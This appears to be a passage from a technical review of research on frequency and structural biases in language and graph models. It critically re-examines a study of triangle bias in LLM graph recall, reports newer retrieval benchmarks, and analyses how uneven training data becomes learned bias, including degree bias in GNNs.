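Wang and colleagues adapted this procedure for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. They used 100 graphs from each of five domains: Facebook friendships, roads, protein interactions, co-authorship, and random graphs. The graphs have 5 to 30 nodes. Each real graph consists of a node's neighbours and the links among them, without the node itself.

A fixed template turned each graph into a story in the style of its domain. For example, Harper and Daniel are friends in a Facebook story, and traffic can flow from the bank to the grocery store in a road story. Proteins and co-authors kept their real names, and nodes in the random graphs were numbered. A short program could reverse the template and recover every graph perfectly.

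After reading the story, the model took a word span test, which psychologists use to distract people and clear their short-term memory. It read sets of two to seven unrelated sentences and repeated the last word of each. The story stays in a language model's input, so the test clears nothing, but it does put some irrelevant text between the story and the question.

The model then had to answer 1 or 0 for each possible edge. OpenAI's software also reported the probability of each answer, so if GPT-4 gave "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, the edge probability was 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Google's software did not, so Wang and colleagues asked Gemini-Pro about each edge 100 times and used the share of "1" answers as the edge probability.

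### Scoring the patterns

Simply counting triangles would be misleading, because a graph with more edges usually has more triangles too. Wang and colleagues therefore used an exponential random graph model (ERGM), which estimates the effect of each pattern while taking the others into account. It gives every possible graph G on the same nodes the probability

P(G) = exp(θ₁s₁(G) + … + θ₅s₅(G)) / c

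where s₁ to s₅ count five patterns in G, θ₁ to θ₅ are the scores to estimate, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. A high score means that graphs with many copies of the pattern are more likely, other things being equal.

Suppose edges have a score of −1, triangles a score of 1, and the other patterns a score of 0. In the graph of five friends, a friendship between Ben and Dev would add one edge and one triangle, because both know Cleo. This would multiply the graph's probability by exp(−1 + 1) = 1, so the friendship has a 50% chance. A friendship between Ana and Eli would add an edge but no triangle, which would multiply the probability by exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, so it has a 27% chance.

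The other three patterns are stars, alternating two-paths and alternating triangles. A two-path is a route of two edges, such as Ana–Cleo–Dev. In the usual definitions, the alternating two-path count rises with the number of pairs that share a neighbour, and the alternating triangle count includes only those pairs that are also linked. Each additional neighbour a pair shares adds less to the count than the one before. Among the five friends, six pairs share a friend, and three of those pairs are friends themselves.

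Wang and colleagues fitted the model to the true graphs and to the recalled ones, and measured bias as the difference between the two scores. On road graphs, the triangle score was 2.90 for the true graphs and 10.21 for the ones GPT-3.5 recalled, a bias of 7.31 (95% confidence interval ±3.49).

### More triangles, in some domains

The table shows the triangle bias and the accuracy of each model. A bias above zero means that the model favoured triangles.

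| Graphs | Triangles, GPT-3.5 | Triangles, GPT-4 | Triangles, Gemini-Pro | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 | Accuracy, GPT-4 | Accuracy, Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.72 ± 1.34 | 0.05 ± 0.78 | −2.29 ± 2.99 | 71.6% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| Roads | 7.31 ± 3.49 | 6.07 ± 3.93 | 2.02 ± 0.29 | 95.5% | 98.1% | 44.7% |
| Proteins | −0.71 ± 4.62 | 0.82 ± 4.28 | 1.27 ± 5.22 | 53.7% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
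| Co-authors | 1.17 ± 4.43 | −1.41 ± 3.26 | −1.72 ± 3.45 | 72.5% | 98.7% | 46.3% |
| Random | 9.57 ± 4.89 | 1.95 ± 1.54 | 1.51 ± 5.04 | 55.2% | 60.3% | 52.4% |

Six of the 15 triangle scores are clearly above zero, and none is clearly below. The two-path score is clearly positive in seven cases. That count leaves out Gemini-Pro's score on the road graphs, which is +6.82 in the main results but −6.82 in the appendix. GPT-4 recalled the Facebook graphs almost perfectly and showed no detectable bias on them in any of the five patterns.

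Across all five patterns, 41 of the 75 confidence intervals include zero and 34 exclude it. If the models had no bias, only about four would exclude zero by chance, so some bias is very likely real. But the bias varies a good deal by model and domain, so the paper's general statement that language models favour triangles and two-paths is too broad.

The road results best fit the idea of a misplaced structure. Road networks tend to be star-shaped, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both recalled them with higher triangle scores and lower star scores. Both models made few mistakes on these networks, though, so a large score can rest on very few errors. For example, a graph of ten places has 45 possible edges, and at 95.5% accuracy GPT-3.5 would get about two of them wrong.

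### Missing and invented edges

Wang and colleagues infer from the edge scores that the models mostly forget edges and that the other biases probably come from forgetting selectively. Twelve of the 15 edge scores are negative, and six are clearly so. GPT-3.5's score on proteins, for instance, is −18.01. (One of the paper's tables prints it without the minus sign, but the scores behind it, 18.19 for the true graphs and 0.18 for the recalled ones, confirm that it is negative.)

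The accuracy figures in the same paper support the opposite conclusion. They include the share of reported edges that exist and the share of existing edges that the model reported. Dividing the second by the first gives the number of edges reported for each true edge. On the co-authorship graphs, 40% of the edges Gemini-Pro reported were real, and it reported 78% of the real ones. It therefore reported nearly twice as many edges as there were, although its edge score was −19.47. GPT-3.5 reported too many edges in all five domains, by 8% to 41%.

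These ratios are rough because they come from averages over 100 graphs, but they show that a negative edge score does not mean that edges are missing. In an ERGM, the edge score describes how likely an edge is when it adds to none of the other patterns, so a graph with a low edge score can still have many edges if its other scores are high. Similarly, a high triangle score may not mean that a graph has many triangles. GPT-3.5's high triangle score on roads was partly canceled by a lower score for alternating triangles, and the paper does not report how many triangles the recalled graphs contained.

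Wang and colleagues give −10 to 10 as the range of possible scores in the fitting, but they don't explain why the score of 18.19 is well outside it.

### People and models on the same networks

For a direct comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the models the two networks that Brashears and Quintane had used.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, network without cliques | 9.52 ± 1.23 | 5.40 ± 0.51 | 11.40 ± 3.07 | 7.63 ± 0.45 |
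| Accuracy, network without cliques | 30% | 32% | 96% | 25% |
| Triangles, network with cliques | 1.71 ± 0.51 | −0.13 ± 5.71 | −1.10 ± 0.86 | 10.92 ± 3.52 |
| Accuracy, network with cliques | 18% | 51% | 96% | 39% |

On the network without cliques, people and all three models favoured triangles. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models may recall information through mechanisms somewhat like those of human memory, but forget less and invent more. Results on the other network give this idea little support, because GPT-4 recalled too few triangles and GPT-3.5's score could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive.

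GPT-4's score of 11.40 also overstates how much it distorted the network. Fifteen people form 105 pairs, so 96% accuracy means four or five mistakes. If the true network contains no triangles, its best-fitting triangle score is as low as the method allows, because any higher value would make the network less likely. One invented triangle can then raise the score sharply. Humans made far more mistakes but got a lower score, so the score is a poor measure of how much a network was distorted.

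The causes probably differ as well. Wang and colleagues point out that people are limited by memory capacity, whereas a model may fail to attend to the right sentence. When they varied the length of the distraction, Gemini-Pro got much worse after even a short one, while the GPT models stayed fairly stable and sometimes improved. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did poorly even when the question followed the story immediately.

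### Guessing at missing links

If the models favour triangles when they recall a graph, they might also favour them when they predict new edges. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 by removing 20% of the edges from each graph and asking for the missing ones. The triangle and two-path scores were clearly positive in all five domains, a more consistent result than in the recall test. GPT-3.5 also tended to predict links better in the real graphs that it recalled better.

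Favouring triangles is often right in link prediction, at least in friendship networks. The study's best evidence of an unwarranted preference for triangles comes from random graphs, where each edge exists with the same probability regardless of which other edges exist, so a shared neighbour is no evidence of a link. GPT-3.5 still had a triangle score of 8.44 ± 4.26 on random graphs in link prediction, close to its 9.57 in recall.

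Even within one model, a bias in one task does not reliably predict the bias in another. GPT-3.5's alternating triangle scores were negative in all five domains in recall but positive in all five in link prediction, and Wang and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for this.

### Does the style of the story matter?

Wang and colleagues also described each graph in the styles of the other domains, for instance by presenting friendships as roads between places. GPT-4's accuracy on the Facebook graphs fell from 99.8% to 52.2% when they were described as roads, and its accuracy on the road graphs fell from 98.1% to 58.2% when they were described as friendships. They conclude that recall works best when the style matches the kind of graph, and that GPT-4 may have learned which structures are typical of each domain.

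If that is right, a language model is biased toward triangles in friendship networks and stars in road networks. But the size of the effect is suspicious. When GPT-4 was given the Facebook graphs as road networks, 37.5% of the edges it reported were real, and it found 37.6% of the real edges. The two shares can only be this close if it reported almost exactly the right number of edges. Together with the accuracy, they imply that about 38% of all pairs of nodes were linked, so picking the same number of edges at random would have done just as well.

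A model merely confused by an odd story would probably not get the number of edges right while placing them no better than chance. A mismatch between the names in the story and those in the answer key would produce exactly this pattern, though nothing in the paper confirms that there was one. The random graphs also contradict the general claim, because GPT-4 recalled them less accurately in their own style, as numbered nodes (60%), than as friendships or roads (79%).

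Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 did poorly on some graphs with at most 30 nodes, even though in another test it made few errors when it had to find a fact in up to 73,000 tokens of essays. They say this gap needs more investigation.

### The warning to builders of graph foundation models

Based on these results, Wang and colleagues warn that a "similar retrieval bias could emerge" in graph foundation models, because their training largely follows that of language models. As a possible remedy, they propose balancing how often different motifs occur in the training data.

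The warning is a conjecture, because Wang and colleagues did not test any graph foundation models or measure how often triangles or other motifs occur in the training data of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Gemini-Pro. A bias learned from frequent patterns could explain their results, but so could simpler causes. For example, the stories list all of one person's friendships before the next person's, so people with a friend in common often appear in neighbouring sentences. A model that sometimes mixed up neighbouring sentences would produce false triangles even if it had no bias towards them.

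The analogy with graph models is also loose, because a GNN receives the edges directly and doesn't need to recall them from a story. The risk is more plausible when a graph model has to supply edges itself, as in link prediction and graph generation, or in a model like Acacia, which reads a graph as a sequence of tokens and can generate one the same way.

### What newer models can do

The three models in the study are long out of date, and their successors are much better at finding information in long inputs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 96.3% on a retrieval test with eight similar items hidden in 512,000 to a million tokens of text, up from 73.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

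GraphWalks is closer to graph recall. The model gets a long description of a graph and must list the nodes at a certain distance from a starting node. If the task were to find the nodes two steps from Eli, the answer would be Cleo. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k* listed scores for 11 models on inputs of less than 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 had the best score, 94%, and the average was 66%. On longer inputs, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported 79.4% for Claude Mythos 5 and 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 at a million tokens.

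OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives no GraphWalks score, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has no section on the test, so the published scores may understate what the newest models can do. These scores only measure how often a model finds the right nodes, so a model that adds false triangles could score the same as one that makes random mistakes.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

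No published study seems to have repeated the motif analysis on current models. *A Spectral Theory of Distortion in LLM Graph Reconstruction* (Shen, 2026) comes closest, testing three small open models on 45 artificial graphs with 14 to 50 nodes. Each model received three quarters of a graph's edges, along with the number of nodes, the density and the average degree, and had to return the complete edge list, a task that combines recall with link prediction.

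| Model | Given edges left out (of 2,364) | Withheld edges recovered (of 805) | False edges added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 34 | 430 |
| Mistral 7B | 109 | 46 | 686 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40 | 1 | 3 |

All three models reproduced at least 95% of the edges they had been given, but they differed in the edges they added. Qwen mostly copied the list. Mistral added many edges and recovered 46 of the withheld ones, about as many as the 41 expected from random guessing. Llama recovered more withheld edges than expected by chance, but more than 90% of the edges it added were false.

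Shen also explains why a single measure of error can hide such differences. One common measure is the average gap between the sorted eigenvalues of the two graphs' Laplacian matrices. Shen proved that for graphs with *n* nodes

(2/*n*) × |edges added − edges lost| ≤ distance ≤ (2/*n*) × (edges added + edges lost)

When a model only adds edges or only loses them, the two limits are equal, and the distance is just a count of edges. Leaving out the friendship between Cleo and Dev would give a distance of 2/5, and so would inventing one between Ana and Dev. The total number of edges can be equally misleading. On one graph of 28 nodes, Llama returned the right number of edges, but 19 of them were false and 19 real edges were missing.

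Shen did not count triangles, but one comparison offers indirect evidence about them. Some of the graphs consisted of dense communities, where most of the withheld edges would complete a triangle. On these graphs, a simple rule that links the nodes with the most neighbours in common recovered 17 edges, while Llama recovered 11 with the same number of guesses. This shows no sign of a strong preference for triangles but does not rule one out. On grids, which contain no triangles, both Llama and Mistral beat the rule, probably because neighbouring nodes had related numbers. How the text labels a graph can therefore influence which edges a model adds. Shen kept all the edge lists, so counting the triangles would take little extra work.

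Language models also seem to produce extra triangles when they create a graph themselves. *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026) compared generated social networks with real ones by their clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of the same node are linked to each other. The coefficient was 0.61 in the generated networks, 0.45 in the real ones and 0.19 in random graphs of the same density. The models had clearly learned that friends of friends tend to be friends, but they exaggerated this tendency.

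In *InsightFlow* (2026), a language model read 46 therapy sessions and drew graphs of how a patient's problems influence each other. Its graphs contained 1.06 triangles on average, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for two human annotators. This is partly because the model drew more edges, with a density of 0.29 compared with 0.25. But the expected number of triangles in a random graph grows with the cube of the density, so the higher density would add only about 56%, far less than the observed difference. *InsightFlow* attributes the extra links to the model checking every possible pair. Experts generally found these links plausible, so the annotators may have missed some of the triangles.

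## How could uneven frequencies in training graphs become a learned bias?

The warning from the graph recall study is based on the assumption that a model will favour whatever was common in its training graphs. Whether a model does so depends on how training turns frequencies into predictions, and on how much information a new graph contains about its origin.

### What can be uneven

Motifs such as triangles are much more common in some kinds of graph than in others. According to the *California road network* page in SNAP, Stanford University's collection of network data, the state's roads form about 121,000 triangles from 2.8 million edges. SNAP's sample of Facebook friendships has 1.6 million triangles from only 88,000 edges, about 420 times as many per edge. If a developer took 90% of the training edges from the roads and 10% from Facebook, about 98% of the triangles would still come from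 Facebook.

Within a single real network, most nodes usually have a few links and a very small number have a great many, as *Characterizing the structural diversity of complex networks across domains* (Ikehara and Clauset, 2017) describes. Link prediction exaggerates this inequality because its training examples are edges, so a node with 1,000 links appears in 1,000 times as many true edges as a node with one.

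Some types of node and edge are also more common than others. Carbon atoms far outnumber bromine atoms in most collections of molecules, for instance. Homophily can be uneven too, as in the artificial graphs from Wander's generator.

Finally, some domains supply far more data than others, as molecules do in the benchmark datasets counted earlier. Sato chose the web for Acacia partly as a "neutral source of data", in contrast to curated citation and molecular datasets. A developer who uses the web doesn't have to choose the mixture by hand, but web data has uneven frequencies too, and a model can learn them just as readily.

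(In spectral graph theory, "frequency" means something else, namely how fast a signal varies across edges.)

### From the training mix to a prediction

Suppose a model learns to predict links, and we look only at pairs of nodes that share a neighbour. In the training data, 90% of these pairs come from social graphs, where two people with a common friend are friends themselves 40% of the time. The other 10% come from road graphs, where 5% of such pairs are linked.

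These rates are roughly realistic. The average clustering coefficient, which measures the same tendency, is 0.05 for the California roads, 0.61 for the Facebook sample and 0.49 for the Google+ sample in SNAP's *Social circles*. The Facebook figure may be too high for friendships in general, because the sample covers selected people and their friends, leaving out many links to outsiders.

If the model cannot tell the two domains apart, it has to give every pair the same probability *q*. When a share *r* of the pairs have a link, the average cross-entropy loss is

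L(*q*) = −*r* ln *q* − (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*)

Its slope is −*r*/*q* + (1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *r*. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards the rate in the mix:

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 5% = 36.5%

This is 3.5 points too low for the social graphs and more than seven times too high for the road graphs.

Suppose the input contains a clue, such as the low degree of both nodes, that is nine times as likely in a road graph as in a social graph. The odds were nine to one in favour of "social" before the clue, so the clue makes them even. The best prediction is then halfway between 40% and 5%, or 22.5%. That is more than four times the true rate for roads, even though the clue favoured "road".

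In general, if the evidence favours "road" by λ to one, the prediction is

5% + 35% × 9 / (9 + λ)

In the table, each row after the first adds one more independent clue of the same strength.

| Evidence for "road" | Probability that the graph is a road graph | Predicted chance of a link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 36.5% |
| 9 to 1 | 50% | 22.5% |
| 81 to 1 | 90% | 8.5% |
| 729 to 1 | 98.8% | 5.4% |

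The error shrinks quickly, but only if the model has learned to use the clues, and using them lowers the average training loss only slightly. Telling the domains apart perfectly would cut that loss from 0.656 to 0.626, about 5%, because predictions for nine tenths of the pairs would hardly change. On the road pairs alone, the loss would fall by 59%. A developer who looked only at the average could easily miss the problem.

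Models also have fewer examples to learn from in rare domains. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes a model's failure to identify the right task from errors in what it learned during training. A model trained on few road graphs may fail to identify a road task and may also have learned less accurately how roads connect.

### Testing the mechanism on curves

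Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, tested this mechanism on transformers by controlling the training mix. Their models received some points on a curve and had to predict others. Each curve was a sum of slow and fast waves.

When slow and fast waves were equally common in training, the models showed no bias toward either. When slow waves were more common, the models were biased toward them when given only a few points, but recovered the correct waves when given enough. Training on mostly fast waves produced the opposite bias. The bias therefore came from the training data, not from a built-in tendency toward simple curves.

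The formula behind these results is the same one used for the roads, extended to any number of domains. In a simpler experiment with two families of linear functions, where the exact answer can be computed, the transformer's errors nearly matched those of the ideal Bayesian predictor.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) proves that an ideal predictor's uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. This matches the table, where each clue multiplies the odds by nine. But the proof assumes that the examples are independent once the task is fixed. In a graph, pairs of nodes from the same neighbourhood overlap, so a hundred pairs may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent examples.

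The proof also assumes that the new task belongs to a type in the training mix. If it does not, more evidence can make the prediction worse. Suppose an ideal model is trained only on graph types with rates of 40% and 5%, then receives many labelled pairs from a protein network where the rate is 20%. Those pairs are more probable under 40% than under 5%, so the model assigns an increasing probability to the network being social. Its prediction rises from 36.5% to 40%, further from the true rate of 20%.

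A real network trained on enough different tasks may avoid this problem. Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on between 10 and 5,000 families of functions and tested them on new families. Models trained on few families did badly on new ones, while models trained on many did about as well on new families as on familiar ones, though they lost some accuracy on the familiar ones. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the same change in other regression experiments, where models stay tied to their training tasks below a critical level of diversity and generalise above it.

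More training does not necessarily help. In a related experiment, Panwar and colleagues found that models trained with intermediate task diversity first did well on new tasks, then lost much of this ability as they fitted the training tasks more closely. Nobody has established a comparable threshold for graphs, and many graph models have learned from fewer than ten graphs.

### Can a model recognise the domain?

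A graph's structure often gives good clues about what kind of network it is. The average person in the Facebook sample has 44 friends, whereas the average junction in California connects to fewer than three others. *Toward a universal foundation model for graph-structured data* describes a model that receives structural features directly as inputs, including degree, clustering and measures of how densely connected the graph's core is. Its developers chose these inputs because they are comparable across graphs, but they should also help the model distinguish a road map from a friendship network.

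Some domains are harder to separate. Ikehara and Clauset trained a classifier to recognise a network's category from its structure, using 986 real and 575 artificial networks. The categories it repeatedly confused tended to have similar functions, constraints or ways of growing. Confusing them may do little harm in link prediction if similar structure means similar link rates. It could do more harm in label prediction, because two graphs with the same structure can have very different homophily.

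*Classification of Complex Networks Based on Topological Properties* (2014) compared density, clustering, average distance and division into communities across domains. It found no significant difference between transport and social networks on any of these measures. This is surprising given the gap between the California roads and Facebook, but broad categories can hide differences between individual networks, and a difference that is not significant may still be real.

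A model also has less information when it makes a single prediction than when it processes a whole network. A two-layer GNN uses only the part of the graph within two steps of a node. At that range, most Facebook users look nothing like road junctions, but a user with three friends might resemble one. If the mechanism operates in graph models, we would expect errors to be largest in such ambiguous neighbourhoods and much smaller elsewhere.

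### When a base rate becomes a bias

A prediction of 36.5% is reasonable if nine tenths of the new pairs also come from social graphs and nothing in the input separates them from the rest, because no other single number gives a lower expected loss.

The same prediction becomes a bias when a city uses the model on road maps alone. The model has learned the training mix correctly, but that mix doesn't describe the city's road maps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, makes the general point that in-context learning "inherits the assumptions encoded by the pretraining mixture". The user may have no way of knowing what those assumptions are.

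A model also should not use base rates when the input already contains the answer. If a complete list of friendships does not include one between Ben and Dev, the model should give that friendship a probability of zero, even though both are friends with Cleo. This is why extra triangles always count as errors in graph recall.

### Frequency effects in language models

Language models provide much more evidence than graph models, because researchers can count words in a corpus and compare the counts with what a model does. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 versions of language models saved during training. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding words,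 and how close it is in meaning to the context. We would expect such strong correlations from a model trained to predict text, and they do not show that frequency leads to mistakes.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, looked for such mistakes in a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Ana whispers to Ben" implies "Ana talks to Ben". In the datasets they studied, when the second sentence did follow, its verb tended to be more common than the verb in the first. They split a test set into cases that fit this pattern and cases that go against it, then tested four models before and after fine-tuning on inference examples. The table gives AUC scores out of 100.

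| Model | Fits the pattern: before | Fits the pattern: after | Against the pattern: before | Against the pattern: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Cases that go against the pattern may be harder, so the gap before fine-tuning is weak evidence of a learned bias. The change after fine-tuning is more informative because the test cases stayed the same. The three smaller models improved by 7 to 18 points where the pattern held. Where it did not, two improved by less than 2 points and one got worse.

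Word frequency is also a reasonable clue to whether one verb implies another. Cheng and colleagues found that general verbs such as "talk" are, on average, about three times as common as the more specific verbs that imply them. Like the shared neighbour in the road example, word frequency helps in typical cases but misleads in others. The study's word counts came from a general frequency database, not the models' training data, so it cannot link the errors to the text each model was trained on.

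### When the prompt contradicts the prior

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a familiar association suggests an answer that the prompt rules out. One example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because people usually walk short distances, but the car has to be there to be washed.

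In their theorem, the odds of the wrong answer over the right one are at least roughly the ratio of two training frequencies, multiplied by how strongly each association leads to its answer. The theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two associations. This is the case in the first row of the road table, where the model has no evidence about the domain. The theorem describes what happens when a model fails to use the prompt, but does not explain why it fails to use it.

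On 500 everyday questions of this kind, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Another 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fit two people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. When the models received only the two names, they chose the wrong one in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and how much it reasoned first. The models could often recall the relevant facts. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered separate questions about both scientists correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those.

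When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the highest error rate fell to 3.4%, and six of the eight configurations made no errors. This fits the idea that strong evidence in the input outweighs a prior.

The link to training frequency is much weaker. Hu and colleagues did not measure how often the associations occur in the training data, which is not public for these models. They tested whether the models simply preferred famous names, estimating fame from Wikipedia page views, article length and links. Every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a preference for famous names would produce. A frequent association between a particular person and fact might still explain the errors, but so might other failures of reasoning.

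### Changing the frequencies

Only an experiment that changes the training data can show that frequency causes a behaviour. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran an early one in *Pythia*. They went back to saved versions of their language models and repeated the last 7% of training on the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For one model they also repeated the last 21%.

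The retrained models were less likely to match pronouns to occupations stereotypically. The effect appeared at all four sizes tested, and the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Only the pronouns in the text had changed, so they must have caused the difference.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, confirmed this on OLMo 2, a newer open model, by swapping pronouns only in documents that mentioned the relevant professions. They also tested whether a model learns a fact, such as the capital of France, from documents that mention both the country and the city. They removed such documents from the stretch of training just before the model had originally learned each fact. Accuracy on these facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer.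 Learning stopped completely only when they removed every document that mentioned either name, which meant replacing 17% to 44% of the text. How often two names appear together therefore affects what a model learns, but it is far from the only influence.

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) found another limit, using verbs that can take two forms, as in "give the book to Ana" and "give Ana the book". It fine-tuned GPT-2 on text in which the more conventional form of certain verbs was three times as frequent as before, and the model's preference for that form rose by 0.73 on the paper's scale. Tripling the less conventional form lowered that preference by only 0.29. If only relative frequency mattered, we would expect the two effects to be about the same size.

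Training can also exaggerate a difference in frequency. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the first OLMo model with its training corpus on 220 occupations. The average departure from an even split between men and women was 0.25 in the corpus and 0.35 in the model's output. Part of the increase may arise because they discarded outputs that mentioned both genders, which tends to make the rest look more one-sided. Two versions of the model trained further on instructions scored 0.21 and 0.25, and one mentioned women more often than men in most occupations. Later training can therefore weaken or reverse an imbalance learned earlier.

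### What carries over to graphs

The derivation applies directly to graphs because it depends on the loss, not on the kind of data. It covers masked link prediction and prior-data fitted networks, since both learn to give the right answers a high probability. Reconstructing numerical features with a squared-error loss has a similar effect, because the best guess for cases the model cannot distinguish is their average value in the training mix. It is less clear whether contrastive training has this effect, because the model has to recognise matching nodes but not estimate how often a link or label occurs.

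In link prediction, however, the developer partly sets the frequencies. Most pairs of nodes are unlinked, so training usually includes only a small sample of the unlinked pairs. If the developer kept every true edge in the example but only one in a hundred of the unlinked pairs, the rates would rise from 40% to 98.5% for social graphs and from 5% to 84% for roads. A link predictor's raw probabilities may therefore be far from the real rates even within a single domain. These errors matter less for ranking. If the model overestimates every road pair with a shared neighbour by the same amount, the order of those pairs stays the same, and a measure such as AUC may barely be affected.

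The evidence from language models is harder to apply to graphs because it concerns particular words, names and facts. These keep their identity from one document to the next, but graphs have no such shared vocabulary. A graph model might instead learn a preference for a pattern, such as closing triangles, which none of these language experiments tested. Many graph models also receive no further training comparable to the instruction training that changed OLMo's output, unless the user fine-tunes them.

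The pronoun experiment would also be hard to copy. Changing "he" to "she" leaves the rest of a sentence almost intact, but removing a triangle changes other properties of the graph. In the group of five friends, deleting the friendship between Ana and Ben removes the only triangle but also lowers both of their degrees. We could remove the triangle and keep everyone's degree the same by replacing the friendships Ana–Cleo and Dev–Eli with Ana–Dev and Cleo–Eli. But homophily for gym membership would then fall from 0.8 to 0.4, as it does in every other triangle-free arrangement that preserves the degrees. If a model trained on graphs altered this way closed fewer triangles, the change in homophily could be the reason.

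## Which frequency biases have been measured in graph models?

Researchers have measured biases in graph models against nodes with few links and nodes with unusual neighbours. They have also measured biases towards popular entities in knowledge graphs and towards the weak forces typical of relaxed materials. Uneven training data could cause all of these biases, but each has another possible explanation. Most of the evidence comes from models trained and tested on the same graph, except in work on molecules and materials, where researchers tested pretrained models on compounds outside the training data.

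### Nodes with few links

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, found that a GCN classifies papers with few citation links in Cora and CiteSeer less accurately than well-connected papers. Hoang, Jeon and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation*, show the same pattern for a graph transformer on two graphs of Amazon products. Rarity cannot be the whole cause of this *degree bias*, because most papers in Cora and CiteSeer have few links.

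Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, collected explanations for degree bias from 38 papers and found that many lacked rigorous tests and some contradicted each other. The most common explanation, which appears in 21 of the papers, is that a node with few neighbours receives too little information or information that is too noisy.

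Their own analysis supports this explanation. Let a node's margin be the network's score for the right class minus its score for a wrong one. If the margin is positive on average, then

chance that the wrong class scores higher ≤ 1 / (1 + R)

where R is the square of the average margin divided by the margin's variance. Averaging over more neighbours reduces the variance, just as averaging repeated measurements does. For a simplified network with one round of message passing, and neighbourhoods that are otherwise alike, the guaranteed value of R is proportional to 1/(1 + 1/*d*) for a node of degree *d*. If the limit on the error is 25% for Eli, who has one friend, it is 18% for someone with three friends and 14% for someone with 100.

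This argument does not depend on how many low-degree nodes the training data contain. It gives only an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't prove that well-connected nodes have fewer errors. In the experiments, they generally had fewer errors on six homophilic graphs. The pattern was not clear on Chameleon and Squirrel, where edges mostly join nodes of different classes, so having more neighbours helps less.

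Frequency could still matter if we count links instead of nodes. A paper with 100 links sends messages to 100 others, so it influences training more than a paper with one link. Subramonian and colleagues also proved that, with the normalisation GCNs use, the limit on how much one training step can change a node's loss grows with the square root of its degree. That limit is ten times higher for the paper with 100 links than for the paper with one. With enough training, the networks still fitted the low-degree training nodes about as well as their design allowed, so this effect matters most when training is short. It could matter for pretraining on huge graphs, where developers may have enough compute for only a few passes over the data.

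The training method can also weaken or reverse the bias. Hu, Bo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning*, cite earlier work in which contrastive training produced less degree bias than ordinary GNN training, and suggest that altered copies of the graph make a model rely less on each node's neighbourhood. *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020) found that node2vec, which learns from random walks, predicted links more accurately for low-degree nodes in the AstroPh network. The paper attributes this to node2vec starting the same number of walks from every node, which covers small neighbourhoods more thoroughly. The choice of measure may also contribute, because "no link" is the right answer for nearly every pair that includes a low-degree node.

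### Nodes with unusual neighbours

A node's *local homophily* is the share of its neighbours that have the same label as it does. For gym membership, it is 1 for Ana, Ben and Eli, 2/3 for Cleo and 1/2 for Dev. GNNs tend to do badly on nodes with low local homophily in graphs where most neighbours share a label. One explanation is that such nodes are rare, so the model learns a rule that fits the majority. Another is that message passing mixes a node's features with those of neighbours with different labels, which would make the node hard to classify even if such nodes were common.

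Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, compared these explanations by including graphs where most neighbours do not match. Nodes with mostly matching neighbours are rare in those graphs, so models should do badly on them if rarity is the problem. The team registered its plan before running the experiments. It tested six GNNs and a plain neural network that ignores edges, training each model 30 times on each dataset with each training method.

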